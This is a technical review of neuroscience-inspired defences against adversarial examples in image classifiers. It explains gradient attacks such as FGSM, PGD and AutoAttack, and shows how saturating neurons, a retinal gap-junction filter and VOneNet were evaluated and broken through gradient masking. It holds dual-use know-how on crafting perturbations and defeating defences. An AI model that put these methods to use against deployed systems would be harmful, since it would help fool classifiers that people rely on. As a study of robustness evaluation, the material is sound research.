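# Brain-inspired defences against adversarial examples: what neuroscience has and has not contributed

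## Adversarial examples, strong attacks and the visual system

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture of a chihuahua that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for a viewer to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and they have proposed many defences. Since at least 2015, some researchers have drawn on neuroscience, copying features of animal and human vision such as the filters of the visual cortex, the noise of neurons or eye movements, in the hope that a model built more like a visual system will be harder to fool.

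Whether a brain-inspired defence appears to work depends heavily on the strength of the attacks used to test it, so this section covers attacks before the visual system.

### Small changes with large effects

To a computer an image is a long list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for models trained on ImageNet (a collection of more than a million labelled photographs), has three brightness values per pixel and so 150,528 numbers in all, each scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A classifier turns them into one score per class and answers with the highest. Its error on an image is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

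maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the weights and δ the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) limits the size of δ, and the images within this limit form a "norm ball" around x. If the model assigns x + δ to any class other than y, and all brightness values lie between 0 and 1, then x + δ is an adversarial example.

The subscript p specifies how size is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget can be interpreted only if the norm is known, because two changes of similar size under one norm can differ greatly under the other. Moving all 150,528 values by 1/255, the smallest step an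 ordinary 8-bit image file can record, gives an L2 length of about 1.5. Turning one black pixel white gives about 1.7, although its L-infinity size is 1 instead of 1/255.

Why should 1/255 matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed simple addition. Take a single linear unit that multiplies each of the 150,528 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every input with a negative one by the same amount. All the contributions now push in the same direction, and the output moves by

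150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Now choose the sign of each change by tossing a coin. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The chosen change is 388 times as effective as the random one. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, an image of medium brightness gives this unit an output of around 2, positive or negative, and a shift of 5.9 is about three times as large.

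Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are usually built from components that behave almost linearly over short distances. They tested this with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value and moves each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images at a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits legible. Training the network on images with random noise of the same maximum size brought no real improvement, as its error on adversarial examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Anyone who hopes to make networks robust by imitating noisy neurons has to account for this result. It also explains why resistance to common corruptions,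 such as blur, fog or noise that no attacker has optimised, is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

### Projected gradient descent

One step is a crude way to climb. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised a stronger attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, which takes many small steps and corrects itself after each. Suppose the budget is 4/255 in L-infinity, the step is 1/255, and some value in the original image stands at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack starts from a random point in the ball, which might put this value at 102. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole image. If raising this value raises the loss, the value goes to 103, and after a fresh gradient perhaps to 104. A further step to 105 would break the budget, so the attack clips it back to 104. That clipping is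 the "projection". All the other values move at the same time by the same rule:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign ∇L(θ, xₜ, y))

where α is the step size and Proj returns the image to the permitted ball. For an L2 budget the attack follows the gradient's own direction instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length fits. After some tens or hundreds of steps the attacker can start again from another random point and keep whichever result gives the highest loss.

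PGD is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This is an upper bound on the model's true robustness at that budget, because a better attack can only lower it.

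Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This gave them some reason to think that PGD is close to the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, and they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD withstands all such attacks. But PGD can fail to find adversarial examples when a model's gradients don't lead towards them, and many defences turned out to produce such models.

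### When the gradients mislead

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are misleading or vanish, so that weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, within the attack budgets the defenders had set.

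Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sorted the causes of obfuscated gradients into three kinds. Shattered gradients come from operations without a usable slope, such as rounding a value to a few levels. Stochastic gradients come from randomness inside the model, which makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it. The brain has all three sources, since a neuron either fires or does not, its responses are noisy, and the visual cortex is full of feedback. A designer who copies the brain faithfully may well break an attacker's gradients by accident and then mistake the attack's failure for robustness.

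There are remedies. Against a shattering component, the attacker runs the true model forwards but computes the gradient as though a smooth stand-in sat in its place. If the component only cleans up the image a little, the stand-in can be no operation at all. Against randomness the attacker averages, a technique with the name expectation over transformation:

∇ E[f(x)] ≈ (1/n) · (∇f₁(x) + ∇f₂(x) + … + ∇fₙ(x))

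Each fᵢ is the same model with a new random draw of its noise. The attacker does not need to know which draw the defender will get, only how the noise behaves on average.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. An unlimited attack should always succeed, because it can replace the image with one from another class. Many authors began using the list to show that their defences were free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject noise into the network and concluded that the list cannot show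 this, because some cases of masking do not produce the symptoms.

The remaining option is an adaptive attack, which someone designs against one particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences this way and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence. Nearly all the original papers had already included some kind of adaptive attack, but the defenders had often reused one that broke an earlier defence without considering what their own required. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known tools, but no single method would have worked against all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks.

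### AutoAttack and its blind spot

The usual standard test of robustness is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and another class's, divided by the spread of the top scores so that scaling up a model's scores doesn't weaken the attack. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly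 under all four attacks.

One of their test cases shows how much the choice of loss can matter. A model for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. It appeared nearly immune to the cross-entropy version of the attack, with 79.7% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 41.2% under the other loss. The cross-entropy attack was weak because the model assigned such high probabilities to its answers that the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere. Across 49 models without randomness, accuracy under the full AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported under attack for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

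Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, but many papers test no further. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes it as still a common choice and objects to testing at a single budget, because robustness falls as the budget grows and a result at one budget can make a model look better than it is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) adds that measured robustness depends strongly on how the tester configures the attack.

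A more serious problem concerns models with built-in randomness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa set out to make AutoAttack fail. They froze the weights of an ordinary classifier and put a small image-cleaning network in front of it. They trained this front end for an epoch or less at a tiny learning rate, so that it passed images through almost unchanged. It was deterministic and differentiable, yet it masked gradients strongly. They then built an ensemble of three such models and picked one at random for each query. Using classifiers adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255, and attacks at 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the following accuracies.

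| Test | One model with front end | Random ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same plus Square | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Boytsov and colleagues used a simple adaptive attack. Because the front end changes its input very little, they made adversarial examples against the classifier alone and fed them to the complete system.

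The table also shows where the standard test went wrong. Masking stopped the gradient attacks. Square, which was designed to expose masking, did so against the single model, but it works by comparing one answer with the next, and that comparison is unreliable when the model changes between queries. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages each gradient over 20 draws but leaves out Square, so a tester who followed the package's own advice would have stopped at about 92%. The failure required both masking and randomness, because AutoAttack worked well against random ensembles of different architectures that the same researchers built without front ends. A defence that imitates noisy neurons can easily have both, so a high AutoAttack score for such a defence is weak evidence of robustness until somebody has tried an adaptive attack.

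### Adversarial training

The engineers' own remedy owes nothing to the study of the brain. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested in another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack from the start of this section. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch of training images, the computer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Changing the weights makes the old adversarial examples out of date, so PGD has to run again. With ten PGD steps per batch, this takes roughly eleven times the computation of normal training.

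Goodfellow and colleagues had used a form that required less computation, with their one-step attack and an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss. The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal, because a model trained only against weak attacks may learn to resist only those. The method also targets only the changes that the chosen norm and budget allow, so training against small L-infinity changes does not guarantee robustness to L2 changes, let alone to rotations.

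### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

Designers of brain-inspired defences borrow from the primate visual system. Cells in the retina turn light into neural signals, which retinal ganglion cells send along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station in the thalamus. Neurons there project to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. *Words as Visual Objects*, a review of vision in dyslexia, explains that neurons in the LGN and V1 respond to elementary properties such as contrast, colour, orientation and fineness of detail, each within a confined part of the visual field called its receptive field. "Simple cells" in V1 prefer a bar or edge at a certain angle, and "complex cells" have the same preference but tolerate some shift in position. From V1, a dorsal stream runs towards the parietal cortex and deals largely with where things are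 and how to reach them. A ventral stream, which supports object recognition, runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

Along the ventral stream, receptive fields widen and neurons respond to more complex features. Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, describe V4 neurons that respond to the curvature of part of an object's outline, and later neurons that respond to combinations of such parts. *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization* states that receptive fields grow about 2.5 times per stage, or nearly sixteen times over the three steps from V1 to IT. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, argued that the brain recognises objects at a glance through a rapid, largely one-way cascade that ends in a powerful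 representation in IT, though they wrote that the algorithm behind it remained little understood. Convolutional networks have a similar structure, with local filters and widening receptive fields, which makes it tempting to transfer parts from one system to the other. The brain's visual areas also have backward and sideways connections, which most image classifiers lack.

### The argument from human vision

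The case for copying human vision is that people who look at the altered chihuahua still see a chihuahua. At least one visual system is therefore not fooled by such changes, and researchers can study, measure and perhaps imitate it. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that adversarial examples made for machines leave human vision virtually unaffected. Mineault and colleagues propose working out how the brain's sensory systems form robust representations, then building those representations into AI. They are optimistic partly because natural selection has had an enormously long time to favour features that hold up in the real world, whereas a network in training will use any feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones that a tiny change can flip.

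This is an appealing existence proof, but it has a gap. The attacker made the chihuahua image with the classifier's gradients, not the viewer's, so the fact that people are not fooled by it shows only that an attack on one system failed to transfer to another. Surviving a white-box attack on human vision itself would be much stronger evidence of robustness. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, call primate vision "the gold standard of robust perception" but use recordings from monkeys to dispute that copying its neural representations would bring adversarial robustness.

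Even if people are as robust as they seem, researchers still have to find out why. Mineault and colleagues admit that it is very difficult to predict which properties of the brain are critical. People differ from classifiers in the wiring of their cortex, but also in their constantly moving eyes and their years of practice at looking at solid objects. The existence argument doesn't show which of these differences explain their robustness.

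## Defences built on saturating neurons and retinal gap junctions

Artificial networks may be vulnerable partly because they add up inputs differently from real neurons. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed simple weighted sums for adversarial examples. Real neurons receive their inputs on dendrites, branched extensions that conduct voltage towards the cell body. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) pointed out that dendrites are full of active ion channels, which disrupt simple addition. They argued that only some tens or hundreds of synapses can sum linearly. Beyond that, a patch of dendrite behaves like a switch that rests well below or well above its threshold, so a small disturbance rarely flips it. They also wanted a defence that needed no adversarial training, because they were unsure whether brains search for their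 own adversarial examples and learn from them.

### Training units to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli did not build dendrites. They kept ordinary units, which still sum all their inputs, and trained them to work where their output is flat. A sigmoid unit, σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), squeezes its summed input h into the range from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative h and is flat there. The training loss gained a penalty:

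λ · Σₗ Σᵢ φ_c(hᵢˡ)

Here hᵢˡ is the summed input to unit i in layer l, and φ_c is the distance from that input to the nearest flat region. For a ReLU, this distance is h when h is positive and zero otherwise. A sigmoid is never completely flat, so for sigmoid units the penalty is the slope itself, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). The penalty applied to every layer, including the one that feeds the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The networks trained well only when the penalty's weight λ started at zero and rose slowly.

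All the experiments used the MNIST digits. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25, and the adversarially trained comparison networks had trained on the same attack. Nayebi and Ganguli reported these accuracies, first on unaltered images and then under attack.

| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, sigmoid | 97.6%, 0% | 92.27%, 81.71% | 97.01%, 94.43% |
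| Three-layer, ReLU | 98.1%, 0.41% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 95.24%, 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35%, 5.62% | 99.32%, 83.83% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained networks in all three cases without training on any adversarial examples. The attack lowered the ReLU network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Iterative attacks did little better. They aimed for a chosen wrong class, and their update rule did not limit the total change to the image. They usually succeeded within ten steps against a normal network, but against the saturated one they failed in several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, even in a run of 30 million steps. A method that also estimates the curvature of the loss failed in most cases after 1,000 steps. A year later, Athalye and colleagues listed the failure of attacks with no limit on the change as a symptom of gradient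 masking.

Nayebi and Ganguli read the failures differently and looked for the source of the robustness in the network's geometry. They moved along a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and found that the saturated network's output stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. At the jump it was sensitive to only one direction in image space. They also found that its weights had heavy tails, with most values near zero and a few very large, as synaptic strengths in the brain do. Heavy tails can help even a linear classifier. If two classes have perpendicular prototypes w₁ and w₂, the smallest L-infinity change that carries w₁ into the other class is

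ε_min = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

The denominator is a sum of absolute values. For a fixed Euclidean length, that sum is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In simulations with random vectors of 20,000 components, this threshold, relative to the strength of the image, was almost 40% higher with heavy-tailed weights than with Gaussian weights.

### Gradients that round to zero

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, proposing that the attacks had failed because of the limits of computer arithmetic.

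A sigmoid unit with a summed input of 20 has an output y of 1 − 0.00000000206 and a slope, y(1 − y), of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A computer working in 32-bit arithmetic stores this output as exactly 1, because it can represent numbers just below 1 only at intervals of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. TensorFlow, the software that Nayebi and Ganguli used, computes the slope from the stored output in its routine *tf.raw_ops.SigmoidGrad*, so the result is 1 × 0, or exactly zero. The same thing happens at any input above about 17. At an input of −20 the computed slope stays positive, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent an output that close to 0. But gradients multiply from layer to layer, so two such units in a row contribute a factor of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

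The fast gradient sign method leaves a pixel unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero. The penalty on sigmoid units, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), makes zero gradients likely because it equals the sigmoid's slope. Training therefore reduced a factor that multiplies every gradient passed back to the image.

Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated networks and counted how many elements of the gradient were zero. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% were exactly zero, compared with none in a normal network, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the few images it did alter.

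They solved this by computing the gradient on a softened copy of the network. Multiplying the input of 20 by a gain of 0.25 reduces it to 5. The sigmoid's output then falls only from 1 to 0.993, but its slope rises to 0.0066, more than three million times as large. (Their own sigmoid network needed gains below about 0.001, which suggests that many of its units received inputs far beyond 20.) They used the softened copy only to find the direction of the attack, then gave the finished image to the original network. For the ReLU network, where the softmax had saturated, they scaled down the last layer's scores instead. Accuracy under the one-step attack changed as follows.

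| Saturated network | Unaltered images | Original attack | Stabilised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code and said they could not be certain the same attack would break the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network. But their sigmoid network reproduced the apparent robustness, saturated activations and heavy-tailed weights of the original, and its accuracy under attack fell to 1.7%. Heavy tails may raise the threshold for an attack, but they did not protect this network. The 30 million failed steps are also weak evidence of robustness, because a single step along a usable gradient is enough for the attack to succeed.

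The failure also had a precedent. Eight months before the saturation paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined a defence with no biological motive that made the inputs to the softmax very large. Carlini and Wagner shrank those inputs, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a class they chose.

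Saturation itself offered little protection because a flat slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image, and an attacker can go further. Suppose a unit reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit with weights of +0.5 or −0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.25 can shift the unit's sum by 784 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 98. Even if half of that is lost because pixels cannot go below black or above white, a unit at 20 ends up at −29, saturated at the opposite end. Large weights are also an easy way to satisfy the penalty, since they push sums away from the middle of the sigmoid, and Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks did have a wider range of weights than normal ones. The dendrites in the original argument limit how many inputs a neuron can add together. The artificial units had no such limit, so their failure is only weak evidence about dendrites.

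*And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (Fontana, 2021) made much the same diagnosis and tried to repair the defence by forcing each unit's positive weights to sum to 1 and favouring units that respond only when many of their inputs are active together. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, its four-layer network kept 76.9% accuracy under the one-step attack and 66.1% under PGD, while a normally trained network fell to 0.2% under the one-step attack. PGD did more damage than the one-step attack, as expected when gradients are usable. However, the results cover only small images of digits and do not show robustness to an attack designed for this network.

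### A filter modelled on gap junctions

The second case begins at the other end of the visual system. Photoreceptors in the retina are joined by gap junctions, channels through which electrical signals pass directly between neighbouring cells. Trenholm and Awatramani, in *Myriad Roles for Gap Junctions in Retinal Circuits*, describe how these junctions widen the region from which a neuron collects signals. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, placed a simulated sheet of such photoreceptors, one per pixel, in front of standard image classifiers. The voltage V of cell i follows

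c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σⱼ g_gap(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

where c is the cell's capacitance. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage towards a fixed value E_L. The second is current through the gap junctions from each neighbour j, proportional to the difference in voltage. The third is the current that the pixel's brightness sets off. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, takes each cell's peak absolute voltage, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 and passes them on as an image. The gap-junction strength g_gap is the only adjustable setting, and it stays fixed while the classifier trains.

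Apart from the peak and the rescaling, this is a linear smoothing operation, so its effect on an attacker's noise can be calculated. The leak conductance is 1.4 nanosiemens, and one of the gap-junction strengths the paper analyses is 5. Under steady light, the filter divides a uniform change in brightness by the leak conductance alone. In a chequerboard change, each cell differs from its four neighbours by twice its own amplitude, which adds 8 × 5 to the divisor. The chequerboard therefore comes through at 3.4% of the strength of the uniform change (1.4/41.4). At a gap-junction strength of 0.5, about 26% comes through. An earlier version of the filter was a denoiser. *A simple blind-denoising filter inspired by electrically coupled photoreceptors in the retina* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared the receptive field of a cell in a more detailed simulation to a narrow Gaussian blur with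 a standard deviation of 0.74, though the receptive field had heavier tails.

The 2026 experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale. PGD had an L-infinity budget of 0.03, about 8/255, and took 30 steps of 0.0012, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if at least 25 of its steps went the same way. With the filter in front, accuracy under PGD was 47.52% for ResNet50, 68.41% for VGG19 and 43.61% for Inception V3. Two simple clean-up methods, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, left accuracy at about 10%. When Yue and colleagues also added random black and white specks to the training images, ResNet50's accuracy rose to 83.09%, close to the roughly 89% they report for the baseline.

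### Whether the attack went through the filter

According to the paper's methods, the attack fed clean images to the classifier alone and computed the perturbation against it. The filter then blurred the finished adversarial image, and the classifier's answer to the blurred version counted as the result. Yue and colleagues took this procedure from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which called it a "gray-box" test because the attacker knows the network and its weights but does not know that a defence sits in front of it. So 47.5% measures how well the classifier with the filter withstands perturbations made for the classifier without it, not robust accuracy against a white-box attack.

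The procedure already had a poor record by then. Guo, Rana and colleagues had reported that their best defence stopped 60% of such attacks, and Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of the strongest defence to 0% by including the transformation in the attack. Some of those transformations were random or had no usable gradient, so attacking them took extra work. Athalye and colleagues noted that for a smooth transformation, computing the gradient through the transformation and the classifier together is often enough.

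With the speckled training images, ResNet50 scored 75.71% under the one-step attack but 83.09% under PGD, which had twice the budget and took 30 steps. This is a warning sign, because a stronger attack should not do less harm. The most likely reason is that PGD's extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the unfiltered classifier instead of the filtered one.

Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a recurrent network of 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond of simulated time, so that attacks could use gradients through it. Both attacks then succeeded. The perturbations looked like the ones that fool an undefended network, and the improvement in robustness disappeared. Yue and colleagues conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient through nonlinear operations. But the main experiments can be explained without such masking, because the attacks in them did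 not use the gradient through the filter.

The cortex sends no feedback to the retina, and Yue and colleagues also suggest that this protects the visual system, because a fixed front end keeps early signals stable while later stages go on learning. That suggestion confuses neural feedback with an attacker's gradient, which the attacker calculates on their own copy of the system. A deployed ResNet50 sends no signals back to its camera either, and attackers fool it easily. The missing pathway might explain why learning in the cortex leaves the retina unchanged, but it would not stop someone with an accurate model of a retina from calculating gradients through that model. Yue and colleagues add that a real retina is far more nonlinear than their filter and should therefore be more robust, which is the argument Nayebi and Ganguli had made for saturated units.

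Both papers also support their results with geometric evidence, which has the same weakness as the accuracy figures. Yue and colleagues report that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, needed more than ten times as many steps when the filter was present, and they propose that the filter places each image at the bottom of a deep well. But DeepFool too took its directions from the unfiltered classifier and used the filter only to check whether the image had been misclassified, and following the wrong directions will itself increase the number of steps.

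### Testing a biological component

Neither defence required a new kind of attack. For the saturating neurons, it was enough to count the zeros in the gradient and reduce a gain, and for the gap junctions, to include the filter in the gradient calculation. The tester has to treat the biological component as part of the model under attack, and check that the attack is changing images in a useful direction before drawing conclusions from its failure. If the filter's 600 simulated time steps are too slow or too awkward to differentiate, a Gaussian blur of similar width would be an obvious substitute when computing gradients, with the real filter still used to judge the result.

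The same blur would also serve as a control. The 2018 paper compared its filter with a Gaussian one as the first stage of a denoising network, and the retinal filter did better by 0.15 to 0.77 decibels on mixtures of non-Gaussian noise. The 2026 paper compared the filter with JPEG compression, coarser brightness levels and adversarial training, but not with an ordinary blur. So even the filter's resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about it may come from smoothing in general rather than from anything specific to gap junctions.

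## A simulated primary visual cortex in front of a network

VOneNet, like the gap-junction filter, puts a fixed biological model in front of an ordinary classifier, but it simulates a later stage of vision, V1. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They had observed that networks whose activity better predicts the responses of monkey V1 neurons also tend to withstand weak attacks better, so they built a simulated V1 directly into the network. They then attacked the whole system with gradients that ran through the front end to the pixels.

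### From Gabor filters to a trained back-end

The front end, called the VOneBlock, replaces the first layers of a standard network. It begins with 512 filters, each of them a Gabor function, which is a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσₓσᵧ) · exp(−x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the image coordinates rotated by the filter's angle θ. The frequency f sets how fine the stripes are, the phase φ sets where they fall within the patch, and σₓ and σᵧ set the patch's width and length. A filter responds strongly where the image contains an edge or stripes that match its angle and spacing.

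Ordinary networks learn their first filters during training, and some of these come to resemble Gabor functions. Dapello and colleagues instead used Gabor filters with settings drawn at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in macaque V1: one for preferred orientation, one for preferred frequency, and one for the size and shape of the receptive field. They drew the phase from a uniform distribution and kept the filters fixed during training.

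The frequencies are in cycles per degree of visual angle, so converting them to pixels requires assuming a viewing distance. Dapello and colleagues assumed that an image 224 pixels wide spans 8 degrees, or 28 pixels per degree. The highest preferred frequency they allowed, 5.6 cycles per degree, corresponds to stripes that repeat every five pixels. To make room for the coarser filters, they used windows of 25 by 25 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 in the first layer of ResNet50. Each filter processes a single colour channel.

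The second stage turns filter outputs into the responses of cells. Half of the 512 channels are simple cells, which pass on positive outputs and replace negative ones with zero. The other half are complex cells, which combine two copies of a filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

simple = max(0, s)

complex = √((a² + b²)/2)

where s, a and b are filter outputs. Suppose striped wallpaper slides past both kinds of cell. As it moves by a quarter of a cycle, the simple cell's response falls from its peak to zero. In the complex cell a falls from its peak to zero while b rises from zero to its peak, and because cos² + sin² = 1, the response stays the same. This reproduces the complex cell's tolerance for small shifts.

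The third stage adds random noise that imitates the variability of V1 neurons, during both training and use. A small trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input. Dapello and colleagues trained everything behind the front end on ImageNet in the usual way, without adversarial examples. They built versions from ResNet50, the older AlexNet and CORnet-S, whose layers correspond to areas of the ventral stream, and all three became more robust.

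### Close to adversarial training, at small budgets

The main comparison used ResNet50 and a ResNet50 adversarially trained on L-infinity attacks of 4/255. Dapello and colleagues reported these accuracies.

| Model | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

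VOneResNet50 came within about a point of the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, and it lost 3.9 points on unaltered images, compared with 13.2 for adversarial training. When Dapello and colleagues averaged accuracy across attacks and corruptions, their model scored 45.6% and the adversarially trained network 42.3%. That lead comes entirely from the corruptions, on which the adversarially trained network did worse than plain ResNet50. VOneResNet50's gains on corruptions were uneven. Its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on foggy ones.

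The white-box column, which needs the most care to interpret, averages six PGD attacks, with two budgets in each of three norms. The L-infinity budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255. The smaller L-infinity budget is a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, so an ordinary image file could not store such an adversarial example. VOneResNet50 averaged about 64% accuracy under the three weaker attacks and 38% under the three stronger ones. At the L-infinity budget of 1/255, its accuracy was 30.3%.

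Dapello and colleagues chose perturbation budgets small enough to show differences between normally trained networks, since larger ones push all of them close to chance. This is a reasonable way to compare those networks, but it puts the adversarially trained one at a disadvantage. That network had lost 13 points of clean accuracy in exchange for protection at 4/255, and the benchmark only tested budgets up to 1/255. In additional tests with larger perturbations, VOneResNet50 withstood attacks about four times as large as ResNet50 did for the same accuracy, but its accuracy was close to chance at 4/255.

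### What happens without the V1 data

Dapello and colleagues also altered the front end one piece at a time and retrained the network after each change. Removing the noise reduced accuracy under attack by far the most. The other changes shifted accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points.

| Change to the front end | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
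| Filter settings drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Simple cells only | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Complex cells only | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |

The first row fits the biological interpretation least well. Here the settings came from uniform distributions over the same ranges, so the bank no longer had V1's mixture of orientations, frequencies and shapes. Accuracy under attack did not fall, and at 1/255 it was about three points higher. Dapello and colleagues conclude that every change away from primate V1 reduced overall robustness, but this change lowered their overall average by 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using the measured distributions instead of uniform ones made almost no difference, though the V1 recordings may still have helped by setting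 the ranges.

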